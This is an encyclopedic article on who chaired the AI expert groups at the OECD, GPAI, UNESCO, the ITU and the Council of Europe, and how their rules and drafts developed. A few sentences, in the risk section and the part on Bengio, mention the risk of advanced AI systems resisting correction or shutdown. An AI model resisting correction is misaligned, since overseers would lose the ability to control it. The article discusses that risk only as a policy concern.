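# Chairs of the AI Expert Groups at the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO, the ITU and the Council of Europe

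## What these expert groups do and what their chairs can decide

Since 2018, five international bodies have set up groups of specialists and officials to write common principles and rules for artificial intelligence (AI). They are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), the Council of Europe and two United Nations agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Each group has a chair, who runs its meetings, steers it towards agreement and speaks for it; in some groups two co-chairs share the post. No chair can make law, but a chair can influence wording that governments later adopt. How much influence a chair has depends largely on whether he or she works with experts writing the first draft or with government delegates negotiating the last one.

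### Five bodies and the force of their texts

The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. Its Council, made up of member governments, can adopt Decisions, which bind members, or Recommendations, which do not. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, contains five principles for "trustworthy AI" and five recommendations on national policy. A country that adheres to it makes a political commitment and is expected to do its best to carry it out. Non-members can adhere too, and in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text. The Recommendation also defines an AI system, in wording the Council revised in 2023, as roughly a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

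Governments launched GPAI in June 2020 to run practical projects, and it grew to 28 countries and the European Union, according to the Indian government portal IndiaAI. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) placed no legally binding obligations on members, left high-level norms and policy to others, and excluded national defence. Its expert working groups produced reports, tools and datasets, each with a disclaimer about whose views it represented, so a GPAI report from those years commits only the experts who approved it. In mid-2024 GPAI moved to merge with the OECD's own AI work. Under the plan in its concept note (GPAI, 2024), all OECD and GPAI countries would participate on an equal footing under the GPAI name, supported by OECD staff.

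UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its General Conference, the assembly of member states, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation has eleven areas of policy action, including data, gender, the environment and health (UNESCO, 2021). A UNESCO recommendation needs no ratification and does not bind states. But UNESCO uses the same procedural rules for recommendations and conventions, so even a non-binding text goes through a fairly heavy diplomatic process.

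The ITU uses the word "Recommendation" differently, for technical standards on how telecommunication networks operate and connect. It describes these standards as non-binding but generally followed, because networks that share them can work together. More than 6,000 are in force, and they become mandatory only where a country writes them into national law. The ITU also runs the AI for Good summit, a conference with no power to set standards.

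The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, is the only one of the five to have produced a treaty on AI. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international instrument in the field. It binds only the states that choose to become parties. The European Union and non-member governments, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia, also took part in the negotiation. Another 68 people from civil society, universities and industry contributed.

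### From mandate to adoption

UNESCO's member states gave the mandate for a recommendation on AI ethics at the 2019 General Conference. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, balanced by region, as the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG). They worked online because of the pandemic and had UNESCO's *First version of a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* (2020) ready in May, before a public consultation planned for June and July. The revised text, UNESCO's *First draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated 7 September and went to governments for comment.

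UNESCO then sent a final draft to member states in March 2021 and put it before a special committee of "technical and legal experts", according to its *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021). The name is a little misleading because the members, though they may well have been experts, were designated by governments and came to negotiate. The committee met for a week in April and another in June. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) counted about 300 participants, with 102 member states represented and 49 observers. The previous chair had led two dozen independent specialists, while the committee's chair had to find agreement among a hundred governments. The General Conference adopted the resulting text that November.

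The OECD moved faster. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), made up of governments, agreed to form the AI Group of Experts at the OECD (AIGO) to scope the principles. AIGO had more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. CDEP turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD committees and approved the draft on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May. The OECD mentions no open public consultation in its account of the process, and the group's mixed membership seems to have served that purpose. Governments had only a few weeks between the last expert meeting and approving a draft, which probably left them less room to rewrite the experts' work than UNESCO's member states had.

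At the Council of Europe, governments took part from the start, so there was no such handover from experts to governments. Each member state's government designates one representative, and these representatives make up the committee. The Ad hoc Committee on AI (CAHAI) studied from 2019 to 2021 whether a treaty was feasible, and the Committee on AI (CAI) took over in 2022 to negotiate it. The chair therefore had to deal with national positions even at the exploratory stage.

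ITU focus groups are further from any final decision. A focus group is a temporary body that prepares material for later standards, and any individual from an ITU member country may join. The ITU's *Report of the third meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2024) includes a revised draft of the working rules. A focus group answers to a parent group, usually one of the permanent study groups that write ITU standards, and it cannot change its own mandate. When it finishes, it passes its documents to the parent study group, which can turn them into a standard through its ITU approval procedure or leave them as they are. According to the draft rules, focus group documents, "although useful", have commonly needed reworking because many participants had never written technical specifications.

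Before the merger, governments did not have to adopt GPAI's project reports. A working group proposed projects, a council of government officials approved them in a yearly work plan, and the experts who led each project signed off the result. Ministers could welcome a report and discuss it. Under the 2024 plan, OECD staff draft a document with the experts' help, and the Plenary, where all member governments sit, must approve it by consensus before it can appear under the GPAI name. The experts thus lost final approval of GPAI reports but gained a way to contribute to texts that governments have approved. They may still publish their own work under an "affiliated" brand, after governments have had three weeks to comment.

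### What a chair can and cannot do

The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) gives the most detailed written account of a chair's job. It came into force in January 2022 and applied to the CAI, whereas CAHAI had worked under a resolution from 2011. According to the Council of Europe's *General overview*, a consolidated version governs the committees of 2024 to 2027.

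Under the 2021 text, the Secretary General draws up the draft agenda "in close consultation with the Chair", and the committee adopts it. The chair conducts the discussion, calls speakers to order if they stray from the subject or the mandate, and decides the order of votes where there is doubt. The chair may also sum up the conclusions whenever they think it necessary. This is the chair's main tool in a body that works by consensus, where decisions are made without a vote. The chair states what the delegations appear to have agreed, and if none objects, that becomes the outcome. Timing matters, because delegations will object if the chair sums up too early and may no longer agree if the chair waits too long.

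The resolution has no article on compromise wording, but by custom chairs of negotiations commonly offer their own text when two delegations are stuck, partly because a government can accept from the chair a sentence it would refuse from an opponent. Chairs also speak for their groups outside meetings. GPAI's 2022 terms gave the country that led its Council a leading role in external communication, under the guidance of the other members. Council of Europe committees meet in private, so outsiders can learn things from a chair's public remarks that the published papers leave out. The chair may also be invited to brief the diplomats who prepare the Committee of Ministers' decisions.

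None of this lets a chair approve a text alone. At the Council of Europe, the chair has at most one vote, as an ordinary member, and has none if the chair's country has sent an additional expert to sit on the committee. Ad hoc committees make recommendations on matters of substance rather than deciding them by vote. If the members are not unanimous, the committee makes a majority recommendation that records the dissent. Steering committees, which are more permanent, decide by two-thirds of the votes cast. They include the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which took over the Council of Europe's AI work in 2026. In the merged GPAI, the Plenary decides by consensus, so one government can hold up a decision whatever the chair prefers. Council of Europe committees approve only drafts. The Committee of Ministers adopts a treaty, and each state then decides whether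 to join it.

Outsiders easily confuse the chair with other parts of a committee, including the bureau and the rapporteur. The bureau is a small elected team of the chair, the vice-chair and a few other members. It helps prepare meetings and keeps work going between them. At the Council of Europe it may take on limited drafting tasks, but it cannot decide questions of substance for the committee. A rapporteur is a member with a particular writing or reporting job. At UNESCO the rapporteur wrote the report of the government negotiations, while at the ITU a rapporteur is in effect the editor of a standard, according to UKTIN's *ITU International Telecommunication Union*, a guide for the British telecoms sector.

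The secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, probably has more influence on the final wording than its title suggests. The Council of Europe's Secretary General is responsible for preparing the documents that a committee discusses and for drafting its meeting reports. The merged GPAI's secretariat does more, writing the outline of a report and then the full text. Before the merger, GPAI's terms kept the secretariat's coordinating role separate from the technical and substantive side of the experts' work. It is therefore hard to tell from the outside, or from the written rules alone, how much of a given document is the chair's own work.

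### Election and length of term

Most of these posts are short. The table below draws on the Council of Europe resolution, GPAI's 2022 terms and 2024 plan, and two sets of ITU rules. The rule for ITU study groups comes from a resolution that ITU (2020) circulated to its members. Governments revised that resolution in 2022, and the ITU's *Candidates for Chairs and Vice-Chairs* confirms that the newer version governed the appointments for 2025 to 2028.

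| Post | Who chooses | Length of term |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of a Council of Europe committee | The committee: two-thirds of members entitled to vote on the first ballot, a simple majority on the second, most votes on the third | One year, renewable once |
| Co-chair of a GPAI working group (2022 terms) | The group's own experts, by simple majority | One year, with two re-elections; more if nobody else is willing or able |
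| Chair of all GPAI experts (2022 terms) | The experts, by majority | One year, with two re-elections |
| Chair or co-chairs of the GPAI Plenary (2024 plan) | Member governments, by consensus | One year |
| Chair of an ITU study group (2018 rules) | The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly | From one assembly to the next, normally about four years; two terms at most |
| Chair of an ITU focus group (2024 draft rules) | At first, the parent group | No fixed term; the group itself typically lasts 9 to 12 months |

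The Council of Europe normally lets one person chair a committee for no more than two years, which is tight for a treaty negotiation. The CAI began in 2022, and ministers adopted the Framework Convention in May 2024, a little over two years later. In exceptional circumstances, a committee can ask the Committee of Ministers to waive part of the rules.

At the ITU, the two-term limit and the formal criteria for study group chairs do not apply to focus group chairs. Anyone from a member country can take part in a focus group, but the chair must come from a member state or a Sector Member, which is a company or other organisation that has joined the ITU's standards arm.

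Experts elected one of their own to chair each GPAI working group, while a country chaired the Council. That country hosted the annual ministerial meeting and served alongside the outgoing and incoming chair countries. The merged partnership keeps this distinction between expert and country chairs. Ministers from Singapore and Korea co-chaired the Council meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). Under the 2024 plan, the co-chairs of expert groups attend the Plenary as observers, who can speak but not take part in decisions. They also sit on a Steering Group, which prepares proposals but has no power to decide.

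### Three kinds of risk

People in these bodies have used "risk" to refer to several different worries. *Harm to rights* comes from particular uses of AI, such as a hiring program that marks down women or a face-recognition match that sends the police to the wrong door. *Unequal distribution* concerns whether the benefits of AI, and the power that comes with it, go to rich countries or poor ones, a few large companies or many, owners or workers. *Catastrophic risk* covers misuse that could kill very large numbers of people, for instance with a biological weapon, and loss of human control, where people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. These categories overlap, since a government that uses AI to watch its whole population both harms people's rights and gains power.

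The mandates emphasise the first two. The title of the Council of Europe's treaty names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and UNESCO's policy areas include gender, development cooperation and labour. The OECD Recommendation refers to discrimination, privacy, inequality and competition. Its wording on control has changed. The 2019 version, which GPAI copied word for word into its terms of reference, called for AI systems to be robust and not "pose unreasonable safety risk". In May 2024 ministers added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This is close to the language of loss of control, though the OECD qualified it with "as appropriate" and the Recommendation does not mention catastrophe.

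## Who chaired the groups at the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

Wonki Min, South Korea's vice-minister of science and ICT (information and communications technology), chaired AIGO, the expert group that scoped the OECD AI Principles. According to the OECD list of participants, he also chaired CDEP, the government committee that set up AIGO and received its work.

### From AIGO to the OECD Principles

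Min was already CDEP's chair when it agreed to form the group in May 2018, which is probably how he came to lead the experts. OpenGov Asia reported that his ministry expected the principles to become a major standard for regulating AI investment and development, and wanted Korea to help write them. The same article linked the plan to a dispute over autonomous weapons, because KAIST, a leading Korean research university, had opened a military AI centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. The five principles that the OECD adopted a year later do not mention weapons. The article quoted the ministry rather than Min, so it does not show what he thought about the dangers of AI.

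AIGO brought national officials together with staff from Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI, trade union advisers and privacy campaigners. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part although they are not OECD members. The group met twice in Paris, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and finally in Dubai. Two subgroups worked on technical questions. Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecoms regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher, moderated the subgroup on what AI is. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute Inria moderated the subgroup on the life cycle of an AI system. These four probably had more say over the technical wording than Min, who had to get the whole group to agree on it.

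The 2019 Recommendation's definition of an AI system specified that people set the system's objectives. The text also divides the system's life into four phases, which often repeat or overlap: design (which includes collecting data and building the model), verification, deployment, and operation and monitoring. Under the safety principle, those who develop and run AI should manage risk in every phase, so a company falls short if it tests a system before launch but then stops monitoring it.

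The other four principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, and accountability. Under the transparency principle, people harmed by an AI decision should get an explanation plain enough for them to challenge the decision.

It is unclear how far governments altered the experts' text. The OECD's background note gives the order of events but not the changes. At least the definition and the life cycle seem to have survived, because both appear in the Recommendation and were central to the OECD's (2019) report on AIGO's work.

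Governments have since revised the text twice. The 2019 definition did not list content, such as text or images, among an AI system's outputs. The Council added it in 2023, after generative AI had made the omission obvious. The second revision, in 2024, added the wording on overriding and shutting down AI systems. It came on schedule, because CDEP had to report on the Recommendation's continued relevance after five years. The OECD described this revision as a response to new technology and policy.

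### Who has led the OECD's AI work since

In March 2022 the OECD created a permanent Working Party on AI Governance and reused the old abbreviation AIGO for it. Juraj Čorba, a digital regulation expert at Slovakia's informatisation ministry, was its chair in December 2024, according to the OECD speaker profile *Juraj Čorba*. He was also co-chair of GPAI, and had led Slovakia's expert-level negotiations on two binding instruments, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, has chaired the Committee on Digital Policy, CDEP's successor, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*.

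The OECD also runs temporary expert groups, and the one on AI futures deals most directly with severe risks. The OECD set it up because policy discussions often covered existing problems, while the long-term effects of rapidly advancing AI remained largely unknown (OECD, 2023). Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, chaired its meeting in late 2024, according to Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024).

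The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that OECD staff surveyed the group's members and presented early results at two online sessions in September 2023, one for each set of time zones. The group used the survey, research and discussion to identify 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, then cut each list to ten (OECD, 2024). The ten priority risks in the OECD's resulting report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, include more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that harm democracy, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and worse inequality and poverty.

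This selection reflects the judgement of one group of experts and is not an estimate of how likely each harm is. Outsiders also can't easily tell which priorities came from the chairs, because the September 2023 sessions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

### GPAI's chairs, 2020 to 2024

GPAI had 15 founding members and four expert working groups. Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the group on responsible AI with Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher at Sorbonne University in Paris. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, founded the Mila research institute and helped to develop deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* called him GPAI's "star recruit". GPAI introduced the two co-chairs on 7 July 2020, and the group first met on 31 July,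 according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). Because the introduction came before the first meeting, GPAI's founders seem to have picked them, whereas the 2022 terms gave that choice to each group's experts.

The Multistakeholder Expert Group brought all four working groups together under one chair. The table shows who held the posts at the time of each year's summit, and its last row covers the lists that GPAI and the OECD left online around the time of the merger.

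| Date | Responsible AI | Data governance | Future of work | Innovation and commercialisation | Multistakeholder Expert Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Yoshua Bengio, Raja Chatila | Jeni Tennison, Maja Bogataj Jančič | Wilhelm Bauer, Yuko Harayama | Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, Jean-François Gagné | Joanna Shields |
| November 2021 | Yoshua Bengio, Raja Chatila | Jeni Tennison, Maja Bogataj Jančič | Wilhelm Bauer, Yuko Harayama, Matthias Peissner | Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, Jean-François Gagné | Joanna Shields |
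| November 2022 | Catherine Régis, Raja Chatila | Jeni Tennison, Maja Bogataj Jančič | Matthias Peissner, Uday B. Desai | Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, Laurence Liew | Joanna Shields, handing over to Inma Martinez |
| November 2023 | Catherine Régis, Raja Chatila | Jeni Tennison, Maja Bogataj Jančič | Matthias Peissner, Lucía Velasco | Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, Laurence Liew | Inma Martinez |
| Last lists (undated, about 2024) | Amir Banifatemi, Francesca Rossi | Bertrand Monthubert, Shameek Kundu | Alexandre Shee, Lucía Velasco | Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, Laurence Liew | Inma Martinez |

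The names for 2020 and 2021 come from the groups' reports, including GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020), *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020) and *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021). The names for 2022 and 2023 come from GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which covers 2022, and its *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). Those in the last row come from GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI* and from the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance*, *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* and *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*.

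Several people served for a long time. Soulié-Fogelman, an adviser to the French industry association Hub France IA, appears in every row. Chatila, Tennison and Bogataj Jančič each served for more than three years, the normal maximum under the 2022 terms. GPAI may have counted their service only from when it adopted those terms, or there may have been no other candidates.

The chairs came from universities, research institutes, companies and non-profits. Tennison worked at the Open Data Institute in London, Bogataj Jančič ran an intellectual property institute in Slovenia, and Gagné had founded the Canadian company Element AI. Régis, who took over from Bengio, is a law professor in Montréal. Shields, a member of Britain's House of Lords, was at the drug discovery company BenevolentAI. Martinez, who followed her, advises companies and governments on technology.

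### What GPAI's chairs said about risk

As chairs, Bengio and Chatila wrote about risk in general terms, with concerns about rights and unequal distribution. In their 2020 foreword they welcomed AI's potential but warned that it could harm individuals and communities if people developed or used it "in careless or devious ways". Their group added in its report that only rich countries or schools might get the best tools, and that badly designed systems could reinforce existing prejudices.

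The group planned five committees, on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and governance. The governance committee came closest to safety testing, since it could have worked on ways to certify and audit AI systems for qualities including safety. After talks with GPAI's Steering Committee and Council, the group prioritized two projects for 2021, on the environment and on social media. It did not prioritize education or governance. It pursued drug discovery through a subgroup on pandemics.

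GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) describes the social media project, which concerned recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. A recommender learns from a user's behaviour, which depends partly on what it has already shown them, so it can push people towards a narrow range of content. Outside researchers had reached mixed conclusions about whether this leads users to harmful material. The group blamed their methods, because outsiders could not vary the algorithm and compare the results. Social media companies do this routinely by showing different versions to different groups of users. The group proposed that governments ask them to measure attitudes to harmful content in the same way, and New Zealand's government invited one company to try it.

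By November 2022 Bengio had stepped down as co-chair, but he remained a member and led the drug discovery project with Alice Oh, a South Korean computer scientist, according to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022). A year later he was no longer on the membership list. Since 2023 he has warned publicly that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems. Neither of the two main projects during his time as co-chair addressed that danger.

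The project list shows that having a famous scientist as co-chair did not by itself put catastrophic risk on GPAI's agenda. It is not a reliable record of what Bengio privately feared, because governments on the Council had to approve the work plan, and by 2022 their stated priorities were climate and biodiversity, health, and human rights. AI systems were also much weaker in 2020.

Under Régis and Chatila, the group rejected the idea of giving machines "responsibility" for their decisions. It argued in its contribution to the 2022 annual report that this could excuse the people and organisations behind them. The experts wanted developers to consider the social and political consequences of using a system in a particular place, as well as whether its answers were correct. Bengio's later warnings had a different emphasis. Audits, participation and clear accountability help a great deal if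 the main problem is how institutions use AI, but they may not be enough if an advanced system can resist correction. The two views are compatible, and the group also wrote about aligning a system's goals with human values.

Alexandre Shee, one of the chairs of the future of work group, told Canadian members of parliament that AI would affect 8% of the working population in ways nobody yet knew, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He took the figure from work with the International Labour Organization and argued that governments still had an opportunity to act. In his group's earlier research, students interviewed companies about their AI projects in 2021 and found that most trials worked but went no further, often because the tool disrupted the way people did their jobs. A program for analysing incidents at a nuclear power plant, for instance, gave the technician too much to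 think about.

Shee's case also shows how close GPAI's experts could be to the industry they studied. In 2023 GPAI listed him as an executive at Sama, a company whose workers in Kenya and Uganda label data for AI developers. That December, before he became co-chair, the group's project with the Oxford Internet Institute published a study of Sama that reported significant improvements in pay and conditions. Neither GPAI's membership list nor the OECD's summary of the study links Shee to the research.

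Martinez was blunter than her predecessors. In 2023 she wrote that advanced AI had "exponentially increased the negative and threatening effect" of the technology, citing bias, misinformation on a huge scale and damage to young people's mental health. Apart from their scale, these are still present-day harms. She also reported that the public blamed AI developers for something that could put the world in "auto-destruction mode", but she did not endorse that view.

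Martinez also used her position as chair to change the agenda. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the US government's representatives asked her for a quick analysis of generative AI. She called the working group chairs together in January 2023 and proposed a meeting between experts and governments, which took place in May. The meeting led to SAFE, a project on the safety and assurance of generative AI and the first to span all four groups. At a workshop in Montréal that September, the organisers cancelled the session on climate change because too few people had signed up, but held both sessions on generative AI. The 2024 work plan thus gave more weight to Shee's and Martinez's concerns, with several new projects on generative AI and jobs alongside SAFE.

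### How much influence GPAI had, and the merger

GPAI's experts complained that governments did too little with their work. In her last annual report, in 2022, Shields called on members to turn the research into practical action and to trust and listen to the experts. The report's main recommendation was that each government consider adopting a project, by joining its steering group or helping to put the results into practice. Money was part of the problem. Canada and France provided the basic annual funding for projects, but the new proposals for 2024 needed more, so an expert group with a good idea might have to wait for a government to pay for it.

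Martinez replied a year later that GPAI experts had presented their work to the US Congress and the European Commission, and that some of it had been used in "Executive Orders and AI directives". GPAI has also said that its social media project influenced the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima Process, the G7's work on advanced AI. In July 2023 its experts proposed that companies release advanced AI models only with a way to detect the content those models produce, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*.

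These claims come from GPAI, and Martinez did not name the orders or directives she had in mind. The G7's request is easier to identify. In May 2023 its leaders called on GPAI to run practical projects in support of the Hiroshima Process. This shows that governments thought GPAI useful, but not that its results changed their decisions. On this evidence, GPAI had some influence on particular proposals but lacked a reliable way to get governments to act on its reports.

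The merger with the OECD, announced in New Delhi in July 2024, partly fixed this by bringing governments into the approval of reports. The old working groups finished their 2024 projects under the previous rules. Most of their last reports appeared that November and December. Two from SAFE followed in March and June 2025, including a survey of AI safety risks and possible solutions. The OECD archives them all with a notice that member governments did not approve them.

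The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* says that the merged GPAI holds a Plenary twice a year and that its expert community has centres in France, Canada and Japan. Government representatives now hold its most visible posts. Čorba co-chaired GPAI in 2024 while also chairing the OECD working party. South Korea and Singapore are the co-chairs for 2026, and the partnership has 44 member countries, Digital Today reported. Ministers Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea led the February Council meeting, according to GPAI. Bae heads the science ministry, where Min was vice-minister when he chaired AIGO.

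## Who chaired the groups at UNESCO and the ITU

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, chaired the expert group (AHEG) that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Adam Al Mulla, a Kuwaiti diplomat, chaired the intergovernmental negotiations that followed. The ITU has no equivalent to either post. Its best-known AI activity is a summit, and its technical groups work separately under their own chairs.

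### The experts' two drafts

Ruttkamp-Bloem won election as chair in 2020, soon after UNESCO appointed the group for 24 months, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. Sang Wook Yi, a South Korean philosopher of science, served on her bureau as rapporteur. Ruttkamp-Bloem said the bureau's most important task was to find efficient ways to include every member's expertise.

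The experts took about six weeks to write UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May. The consultation that summer drew more than 800 online responses, and about a thousand people joined regional meetings and workshops. Together these produced over 50,000 comments, and the AHEG had until early September to deal with them. Its 24 members can't have discussed every comment, so whoever sorted them, most likely the bureau and UNESCO's staff, probably had a good deal of influence over the second draft.

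In May the experts had listed trustworthiness as a separate value. In September they treated it as the result of following all the other principles, and made monitoring by governments, companies and civil society an essential condition. The May version also warned that in the long term AI might challenge people's special sense of "experience and consciousness", but added that it did not yet do so. By September the experts had replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and dropped that reassurance.

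The September draft also allowed people to hand control to an AI system in limited contexts, but the decision to do so and ultimate responsibility had to remain theirs. This rule does not address loss of control.

One of the experts' more unusual ideas survived every stage. Both of their drafts described each person as part of a greater whole, which "is diminished when others are diminished". UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that when Britain asked for the source, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through other people. The adopted version is more positive and describes a whole that thrives when all its parts are able to thrive. In *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, a talk to scientists, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2023) used almost the same words to argue for global rules. She may well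 have contributed the idea, though the AHEG had members from every region and someone else could have proposed it.

### Al Mulla and the government negotiations

Forty-eight member states and two observers sent comments on the September draft. UNESCO's staff, rather than the AHEG, worked these into a new text in January and February 2021. Al Mulla's committee got through only a very small part of it during its first week of meetings in April.

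Al Mulla changed the procedure to deal with the delay. Delegations agreed to discuss only amendments that were very important to their countries, concerned the substance, kept the text effective and did not repeat earlier debates. Between the two formal sessions, he led 12 days of consultations in which 130 experts from 70 countries went through more than 300 amendments. The experts had no power to decide anything, but in June the full committee approved most of the paragraphs they proposed.

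Al Mulla had no special say over the substance of the text, but he could keep late amendments out of it. Iran missed his deadline for an amendment citing a 2005 UN agreement on the information society, so he did not put it up for discussion. When Russia proposed new changes to the passages on assessing AI's ethical impact, he had its concern noted in the report instead.

Governments still changed some of the experts' wording. The September draft gave people "the right to be aware" when someone uses an algorithm to make a decision. Some delegations wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the committee stopped describing access to information and being told about algorithmic processing as rights. It still described privacy as one. Even in a non-binding text, this change probably gives people a weaker basis for demanding an explanation.

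The committee also scaled back the experts' legal aims. The experts had expected ethical standards and international law to help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms across the globe". Some governments objected that nobody had a mandate to harmonise these laws and that a variety of rules might allow for improvement. The agreed wording refers only to "developing AI-related norms", in full respect of international law. At Russia's suggestion, the committee specified that states apply the Recommendation voluntarily.

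However, delegations kept the protection of whistle-blowers and the precedence of human rights over local custom, which Iran and Russia had wanted to delete. They also kept the provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, although Japan commented that it was important to leave the question open.

Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, led the work for the secretariat. In *From code to cooperation* (Mail & Guardian, 2025), written while she was running for director-general, she took credit for leading UNESCO's work on the framework and named Ruttkamp-Bloem as the leader of the drafting. That is a fair description of 2020, but the secretariat took on a larger share of the work in 2021, when Ramos's team revised the text after governments had commented on it and
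 supported the negotiations throughout. The rapporteur mentioned only one intervention by the chair of the AHEG.

### Two criticisms of the Recommendation

Ruttkamp-Bloem was answering a serious criticism from some governments, which feared that readers would take the text to mean that human rights law was no longer fit for purpose and that ethics should replace it. They had some reason to worry, since the experts had described ethics as "a dynamic basis for the normative evaluation and guidance of AI technologies". She assured them that nobody intended to replace the law and said that ethical reflection could help people understand the issues. This only partly satisfied the delegations, who insisted on a clear order, with human rights law as the most important source and ethics as guidance where technology moves quickly.

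She was still making the case three years later. In TUM IEAI's *Reflections on AI* (2024), an interview with an AI ethics institute in Munich, she called ethics "the first kind of flag" for breaches of human rights, arguing that ethicists can point out a new harm before lawmakers have written a rule against it. But she accepted that ethics is soft law and sometimes cannot do what human rights law can.

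The other criticism is that documents of this kind do not change what companies do. Ruttkamp-Bloem made it herself before governments adopted the Recommendation, writing in *The quest for actionable AI ethics* that guidelines on AI ethics seemed, on the whole, to have no significant impact on practice. She proposed making them "actionable", and UNESCO followed the Recommendation with two tools. The readiness assessment helps a government find out whether it has the laws, skills and infrastructure to apply the text. The ethical impact assessment covers the effects of AI systems. Russia had called the Recommendation's section on monitoring premature, and the secretariat replied that developing such tools was part of UNESCO's mandate. The committee had already specified that UNESCO would work only with interested states.

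Ramos wrote in 2025 that the Recommendation was guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that governments ignored it, but Ramos ran the programme, and a national strategy does not show that a company changed a product. UNESCO still considers the work of putting the text into practice unfinished. At its fourth global forum on AI ethics, held in Riyadh in September 2026, deputy director-general Åsa Regnér said that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

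### What Ruttkamp-Bloem has said about risk

Ruttkamp-Bloem later held more senior advisory posts. She had joined COMEST, UNESCO's standing commission on the ethics of science and technology, in April 2020 for a four-year term, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020). She was its rapporteur in 2022, according to the World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, and its chair by April 2024. By then she also sat on the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body, which had published an interim report in December 2023. A biography on the website of the Dutch research institute HCSS, accompanying its *Responsible by Design* (2025), lists both posts but calls the advisory body "newly convened", so it was probably out of date by 2025.

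Her argument for global rules starts with companies' failure to regulate themselves. In her 2023 talk she linked self-regulation to human rights violations and to "blue-washing", where a company advertises ethical commitments it does not keep. She also noted that groups in the United States and China hold the large majority of AI patents. Most other governments therefore have little control over the companies whose systems their citizens use. If a few countries pass strict laws, companies may respond with "ethics dumping", moving practices that would be unacceptable at home to places with weaker protection.

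She then drew on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that modern risks cross borders and affect future generations. She said AI reaches so deeply into individual lives that the harm would ultimately be to humanity as a whole. A year later she added that international regulation may be the only protection some people have.

Ruttkamp-Bloem said that countries often share a value but express it differently, in reply to the objection that they disagree too much about values to write common rules. Privacy, for example, matters both in cultures that emphasise individual rights and in those that emphasise duties to the community. Her reply works less well for some of the arguments in Al Mulla's committee, where Russia objected to "gender diversity" on the grounds that not all countries recognise the concept.

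Much of her concern is with agency, which she takes to include the right not to be manipulated and the right to be the person you want to be. In 2024 she argued that governments and companies have a positive duty to make sure AI does not threaten anyone's ability to live well. Her example was the claim that generative AI would transform African education for the better. She said that children in rural areas might not be able to use it at all, and that others might use it without a teacher to guide them when the answers were poor.

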